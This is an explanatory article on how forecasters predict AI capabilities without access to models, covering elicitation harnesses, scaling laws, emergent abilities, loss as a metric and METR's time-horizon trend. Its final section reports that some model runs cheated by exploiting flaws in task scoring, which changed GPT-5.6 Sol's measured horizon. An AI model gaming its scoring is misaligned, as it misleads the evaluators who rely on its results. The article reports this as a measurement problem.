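# Forecasting what future AI systems will be able to do without access to them

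## What forecasters have to work with when a system cannot be tried

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what an AI system will be able to do before the forecaster can test it. Forecasters count something as a capability if the system can do it with good prompting and suitable tools and resources, even if it doesn't usually do it. Most forecasts concern large language models, which are programs that learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks.

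What forecasters have to work with depends on why nobody can test the system. Sometimes the system does not exist yet. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), for example, the research organisation Epoch AI guessed how much computation OpenAI would put into "GPT-6", which was then only a name for whatever flagship model OpenAI would build next.

At other times the system exists, but only its developer and partners the developer selects can use it. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published a study of the developer Anthropic that drew partly on such models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had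 earlier reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included the unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the internal models ruled this out.

Nobody knows what a system that has not been built will be able to do, and budgets, rivals and discoveries can still change its design. A withheld model already exists, so its developer knows what it can do or could find out by testing it. What the public learns depends on how much the developer chooses to publish, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*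 (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

### What a hands-on test provides

Testing usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a project's code from before a repair and a written description of the fault, then writes a change to the code. Two sets of automated tests then check that the change fixes the fault and that everything that worked before still works.

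A tester with access can see a model's score, read what it did, change the conditions and run it again. OpenAI's staff did this in July 2026, when their model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When the staff kept the reasoning and had older material summarised instead of deleted, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

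This work is called elicitation, and it includes the prompting, tools and computing budget that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found an even larger effect with a later model. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's methods for managing long conversations. ARC Prize now publishes both figures because the standard harness compares all companies' models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

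Someone without access has only the published score and may not know which conditions produced it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admitted that it had printed the comparison too. With the standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large increase, but a forecaster who fitted a line through the mismatched scores would have counted a change of software as progress in the model.

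### From inputs to a score to real work

Nearly every forecast made without access starts from a system's inputs, meaning the computation, data and research effort that go into it. The forecaster infers a test score from these inputs, then infers from the score what the system could do in real work, and either inference can be wrong.

Outsiders most often estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about a hundred times as much as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to continue that trend. GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Even exact compute figures, taken alone, would have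 led a forecaster to rank the two models in the wrong order. Epoch AI attributes this to better methods for post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after pre-training, its first long pass through text. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training as had previously taken $200 million.

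Training computation is also hard to define. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, but GPT-5 probably used more computation than GPT-4.5 if the experiments leading up to the final run are included. It is also unclear whether a small model's total should include the training of a large model that generated data for it.

SWE-bench Verified scores overstate how many AI-written code changes maintainers would accept, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, because some broke other code or did not properly fix the fault and others were badly written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of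 human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. After METR scaled its figures to allow for this inconsistency, the maintainers' pass rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, conditions few human programmers face, and better elicitation might have closed much of the gap. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be a different size for current systems. But a forecaster who had correctly predicted a score of 60% would have been wrong to take it to mean that 60% of real faults would be repaired. Epoch AI's judgment in *The future of AI* points to the same weakness, since it found that forecasts for 2025 were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on real-world impacts.

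Benchmark scores also become less useful once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and calls this the limit of what the test can measure. A better model could score at most two percentage points higher, so its score would show little of the improvement.

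Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. They take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ and divide the difference by its expected statistical noise:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test questions, and its square root keeps very large tests from dominating. $S$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the leading models' scores are too close to distinguish. On a test of 2,500 questions, scores of 96% and 94% give $S \approx 0.81$, while 96% and 80% give about 0.002. Five models tied at 30% would also give a high value, but that may only mean that current models are stuck, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation, which was more common in older benchmarks. Saturation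 is one reason forecasters use composite measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. METR's figure of 1.9 uses Anthropic's version of this index.

### The evidence that remains

A developer planning a large model can train small ones first and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error or score to its training compute, size or data. How well this works depends on what is being predicted. A model's average error in guessing the next piece of text falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks often do not improve as smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, scattered, showed no trend, or even fell as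 the models improved. Small differences in set-up also mattered. Scores on one test of common-sense questions followed a clean curve in one laboratory's data but rose and fell in another's. The paper's conclusion covers only current practice, and better methods may raise the share of predictable tasks.

Outsiders can rarely train a series of models, but they can plot the published results of earlier systems and extend the line. Forecasters can do this without a theory of why progress happens, but they get no warning when the causes change. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic seemed to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. A straight line through those two earlier years would have predicted about half of the past year's gain.

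Expert judgement can draw on evidence that trend lines do not contain, but it can also be badly wrong. Before ARC Prize released its games, its staff expected that people would keep needing fewer moves than machines to solve them. Astra, with the harness suited to it, needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. Insiders' impressions are not a safe substitute. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls, and a person who works faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

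Forecasters can use statements from a withheld model's developers, who know the most about it. But developers also choose which results to publish, and they have products to sell. Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR's study appeared. An outside reviewer with access helps, though readers then have to trust the reviewer about whatever the company redacts.

Other forecasters reason about what must limit any AI system, or what no known obstacle rules out, which doesn't require measuring a particular model. Phil Trammell, in a report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, argues that even millions of automated researchers might be slowed by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. Such arguments can bound what is possible, but they rarely show when it will happen, and people who have studied the obstacles closely remain unsure of them. METR saw no evidence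 of obstacles that would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae, it had changed its mind several times during the study and had little confidence in the conclusion.

### Medians, intervals, calibration and conditions

Suppose five forecasters predict the year a machine will first do some task, and their answers are 2028, 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2080. The median is the middle answer, 2035. The average is almost 2044 because the one late answer pulls it up, so surveys usually report medians. A single forecaster can also have a median, which is the date she thinks the event is as likely to come before as after.

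An interval is a range with a probability attached. METR's estimate of 1.9 came with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which accounts for noise in the scores but assumes the method of calculation is sound. METR gave a wider range, 1.3 to 3, for the pace of improvement itself rather than the pace on Anthropic's index.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If she gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen; if only forty do, she was overconfident. A single outcome is weak evidence about her calibration, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

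A conditional forecast applies only if something else comes true. Epoch AI's guess about GPT-6 was partly conditional. Epoch AI reasoned that post-training could not keep growing so much faster than the rest of training for much more than a year, and that if developers then went back to enlarging the whole training run, GPT-6 would need much more computation than GPT-5. If developers had not gone back to doing that, the guess would have remained untested.

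### Andrew Ng's table of 2016

Medians and intervals describe uncertainty only about questions that somebody thought to ask. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI systems of the time could and could not do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, found that the table included none of the abilities that seemed most important nine years later: answering questions, reading comprehension, making images, programming and mathematics. Someone who had correctly predicted the trend for every item in the table would have had no forecast for programming.

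Ng's table described the systems of his day and was not a forecast. Erdil criticizes forecasters who treat such a list as the range of what future systems will do. He includes Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, whose 2013 economics paper tied automation to tasks for which a programmer can write out rules in advance, just before systems that learn without such rules came to dominate the field. He also includes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could do about 20% of tasks, automating 23% of those would be profitable, and automation would cut their cost by about 15%, which comes to roughly 0.8%. Erdil finds this calculation reasonable for a cheaper and better version of the language models of the time, but it leaves out every task that those models could not do at all.

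For such tasks, Erdil would start from the task's intrinsic difficulty, judged by how much computation the human brain needs for it, how much training data exists, and how easily one can tell success from failure. His case for this method is weaker than his case against extrapolation. His examples are mostly failed extrapolations, and his best-known example of reasoning from first principles, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, cannot be checked yet. He also grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level.

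## Predicting GPT-4 from much smaller models

Developers usually find good settings for a small model by training it many times. GPT-4's training run was too large for that, and OpenAI wanted early assurance that the run was going as it should. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how, before training ended, OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss and its success at programming problems.

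### The final loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, while at 90% the loss would be 0.11 and at 100% it would be zero.

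In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most widely used formula for how loss falls as models grow, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recount. It uses the number of parameters *N*, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of training tokens *D*:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{r}} + \frac{B}{D^{s}} + c$$

The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Training compute *C* is proportional to *N* times *D*. If a developer divides its compute between the two in the way that gives the lowest loss, both fractions shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and the formula becomes

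$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c, \qquad b = -\frac{rs}{r+s}$$

OpenAI fitted this second formula to small models it had trained by the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at any partial results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three small models use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute and reach losses of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5, so each increase halves the part of the loss that training can still remove. That part must have been 2.0, then 1.0, then 0.5, which leaves *c* = 1.0, *a* = 2 and *b* ≈ −0.15. A model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest is two more hundredfold increases away, so the removable part falls to 0.125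 and the predicted loss is 1.125.

A plain power law through the last two points, without the constant, would have predicted 0.84, which is lower than any model could reach. Extrapolation also magnifies small measurement errors. If the middle model's loss had been measured at 2.02 instead of 2.00, the calculation with the constant would have given 1.08.

OpenAI reports that its formula predicted GPT-4's loss "with high accuracy", and shows this in a graph, but doesn't state the size of the error. The graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, which OpenAI kept secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the fit from the report.

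Other researchers have found such curves hard to obtain. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so for some years developers trained large models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow at the same rate. Subsequent work traced much of the disagreement to choices that mainly affect small models.

Lourie and colleagues think poor tuning is the main reason small models give unreliable curves. They fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no curve. With 64, the curve was visible but extrapolated badly, and it became accurate only with 256. Even then, they warn against relying on extrapolated losses, because small errors compound. The test model had about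 eight times as many parameters as the largest model they fitted, so they extrapolated much less far than OpenAI did.

### The programming problems

Loss is hard to translate into anything a user would notice, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The model writes a function in the language Python, and automated tests check it. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass. OpenAI found that, for a suitable set of problems *P*, pass rates followed approximately

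$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left side is the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over the problems. For example, pass rates of 50% and 10% on two problems give 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.50. The constants α and *k* are positive and come from fitting the formula to smaller models, which here used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula has no constant term like *c*, so it implies that pass rates approach 100% as compute grows.

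If a model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero and the logarithm is infinite. Measuring a very low pass rate also takes an enormous number of attempts. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It then recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

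This was a real forecast over a large gap, and it mostly came true. But OpenAI only predicted how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that much weaker models could already solve some of the time. It made no prediction for problems that small models could not solve. The formula also could not have predicted the figure most people would have wanted, GPT-4's score on the whole benchmark. GPT-4 scored 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

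The same report includes a task on which the results of smaller models were a misleading guide to GPT-4's. The Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Scores fell as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted an especially low score for GPT-4.

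An accurate forecast of loss would not have helped much here, because loss is an average over a huge variety of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The model has learned to multiply, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00045, so a forecaster could predict the loss to three decimal places and see no sign of the new ability.

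### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they conclude that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where the score jumped. Google's LaMDA models did not make a similar jump until about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

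Experts misread at least one of these cases. The largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or its training objective was the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model of about the same size. Google later trained PaLM without those changes, using 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and it did better than chance.

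Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

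| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Per-token accuracy rises by 20 percentage points between the first row and the third, while the score rises by less than 3 points. When per-token accuracy rises by about the same amount again, from 80% to 99%, the score rises by almost 80 points. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. A short test exaggerates the effect, since the models in the first two rows would most likely score exactly zero on 100 questions. Real tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

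They tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. The jumps also disappeared when they still counted wrong answers but used many more questions, because the larger test showed that the small models were slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit or none on multiple-choice questions.

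This makes some sudden improvements predictable in principle. A forecaster who knows how per-token accuracy is rising and how long the answers are can work out when the score will rise sharply. That sharp rise still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct, since a sum with even one wrong digit is wrong.

The metric also does not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection and pointed out that some emergent abilities appear in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability they assigned to the correct choice, and by a related measure of error. Neither measure has a built-in threshold, but performance still began to improve only after the models' loss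 fell below a certain level.

Chance can also matter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained small models to add and then tested them on longer numbers. Models whose training differed only in its random starting point fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, then for some abilities even a perfect theory of scaling could give only the probability that a particular training run will produce them.

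### Predicting scores instead of loss

One response is to make the prediction in two steps, first from compute to loss and then from loss to a benchmark score. Samir Gadre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the second step follows

$$y = a e^{cx} + b$$

where *y* is the result on the task, *x* measures how well the model predicts a chosen body of text, and the constants are new ones that the researchers fit for each task. The method has some support. Models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to get similar scores, and Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that this holds even across different designs, provided that the training data stay the same.

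That condition is hard to meet when a developer changes its data from one generation to the next. Lourie and colleagues' 2025 study of 46 tasks also shows that comparisons between models can depend on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. When the researchers measured loss on program code instead, the order reversed, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

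Multiple-choice tests add another source of error. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of scores on these tests to the probability that models put on wrong choices. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. It scores the point if the three wrong answers get 25%, 25% and 20%, but loses it if one of them gets 40%. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to know how the probabilities of the wrong choices change with scale.

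In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed the published scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks instead of training any models. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this general factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then used the factors to predict scores on harder tasks with an S-shaped curve.

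To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The predictions worked well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and much better than predictions from compute alone did. With many more models on the graph, the sudden jumps looked like steep but smooth curves. Ruan and colleagues also recorded their formulas in May 2024 and found four months later that they predicted the results of 20 newer models well. They predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5, although each of these tests held out only one or two models.

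Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks. Their method is useful when a developer publishes some scores but withholds the model. If the model does not exist yet, forecasters have to predict the simpler scores first, and any error in those predictions carries over to the final forecast.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case, in which every existing model still performs at chance. They found that fine-tuned models, which are trained further on examples of one task, begin to improve at an earlier, weaker stage than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and that more fine-tuning data makes improvement begin even earlier. So they fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, recorded where improvement began each time, and extrapolated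 back to almost no data to estimate where models without fine-tuning will begin to improve.

On all four benchmarks they tried, the estimate was within 0.1 of the true loss at which improvement began. An error of 0.1 is larger than it sounds. In a separate exercise with Meta's LLaMA 2 models, a difference in loss of 0.15 corresponded to going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. The method also didn't predict far ahead. It worked for models with 4.3 and 3.9 times as much compute as those used to make the forecast on two of the benchmarks, and only 2.3 and 1.9 times on the others. Snell and colleagues compare this with the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which concerned problems that small models could already solve. A fourfold increase in compute is only a small part of the hundredfold increase between GPT generations. A forecaster also has to know in advance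 which task to collect examples for.

### Reinforcement learning and the return of loss

These methods mainly concern pre-training. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Ruan and colleagues had some success predicting gains from prompting techniques, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning, but reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training method with long, "log-linear" improvement, which usually means that each doubling of training adds roughly the same gain. If other developers find the same regularity, they could predict the later part of a run by extending a line from the early part, though a percentage score can't follow that line past 100%. The paper is a company's account of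 its own model, however, and a regular curve in a finished run is weaker evidence than a prediction made before the run, like the one OpenAI made for GPT-4.

OpenAI has gone back to loss as a general measure of progress. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures on 22 November 2026 and proposed that developers use such measurements to set shared safety limits. The figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* are log-perplexities (another name for loss), and they again come from the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. If the logarithms are natural, the three models gave the right token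 a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also writes that it had not been clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear at the levels where they did. His forecast therefore gives precise figures for loss but almost no detail about abilities. The lowest possible loss is also unknown. Pachocki thinks that as models approach it, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in ability, which would make the figures harder to interpret when they matter most.

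Pachocki's own graph suggests that loss fails to capture much of what models can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training and to models that reason at length before answering. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of the measure, since reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. GPT-4.5, which was widely seen as a disappointment according to Transformer, has about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Someone who had correctly predicted all these losses in 2023 would still have greatly underestimated the models of 2025.

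Loss fell quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI's contribution to its own development. Mowshowitz accepts that loss and mathematical ability improved together, but notes that many other things also improved at the same time, so the lower loss may not explain the results.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because companies split text into tokens differently and measure loss on different material. Microsoft could place its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's scale only because it used the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

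## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI systems complete

The best-known trend that outsiders extrapolate is the trend in time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The scale has no upper limit, unlike a percentage score, because there can always be a longer task.

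### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus describes one of the longest, in which a programmer has to write code that processes payments and catches duplicates, even when the payments arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and an expert needs 23 hours 37 minutes to complete the task, according to METR's data.

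To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current results, explains that METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed to check the task.

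METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the task's length. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \log_2(t/h)}}$$

The constant β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

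The forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR first estimated GPT-5 to have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, and an 80% chance on 25-minute tasks. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope (β) of about 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds or less.

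The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

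### From horizons to a date

These are METR's estimates for some leading models. The first five come from its January 2026 table, and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
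| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, such horizons lie near a straight line, which means that they double at regular intervals. If the doubling time is *T*, the wait until the horizon grows from *h*<sub>0</sub> to *H* is

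$$T \times \log_2(H/h_0)$$

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date of the trend line. The 2025 paper put it at about seven months (207 days) for models released since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the doubling time from three starting dates. The last column below extends each new line from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours, which takes about 3.4 doublings.

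| Models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 665 days |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 443 days |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 300 days |

METR first listed a model with a time horizon of around 16 hours in May 2026. Counting from then, models would reach a horizon of one working month in March 2028, July 2027 or March 2027, depending on the trend line used. For the trend since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which puts the middle forecast between 362 and 545 days after May 2026. That interval allows for chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for a change in the pace of progress.

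METR defends its exponential trend on the grounds that it fits the data well. In its 2025 paper, METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbola, which steepens even on a logarithmic scale, and both fitted much worse. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. Without one, tiny differences in the data would put the curve's final level almost anywhere.

Extrapolating the trend has sometimes given better predictions than arguments about what drives it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments for expecting time horizons of eight hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, much closer to the old trend. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically,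 so progress had sped up without a large jump.

### Too few long tasks

The measured horizon of a strong model depends on the few tasks it fails. METR's enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other times were estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left few that could show where its ability ended. The interval for its horizon, 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, more than the extrapolation from 16 hours to a working month. Lee reports that David Rein of METR warned readers to take the noise in this estimate seriously. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

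Because there is so little data on the longest tasks, the details of the calculation matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note on the effect of its modelling assumptions.

A model's measured horizon also depends on how METR scores cheating. METR searches for runs in which a model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to change the result. In June 2026, METR arrived at three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and did not consider them robust. A small change in scores can have a large effect on the horizon. If counting the suspect runs as successes raised a model's success rate on tasks as long as its old horizon from 50% to 60%,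 and its curve were as steep as GPT-5's, its horizon would grow by 64%.

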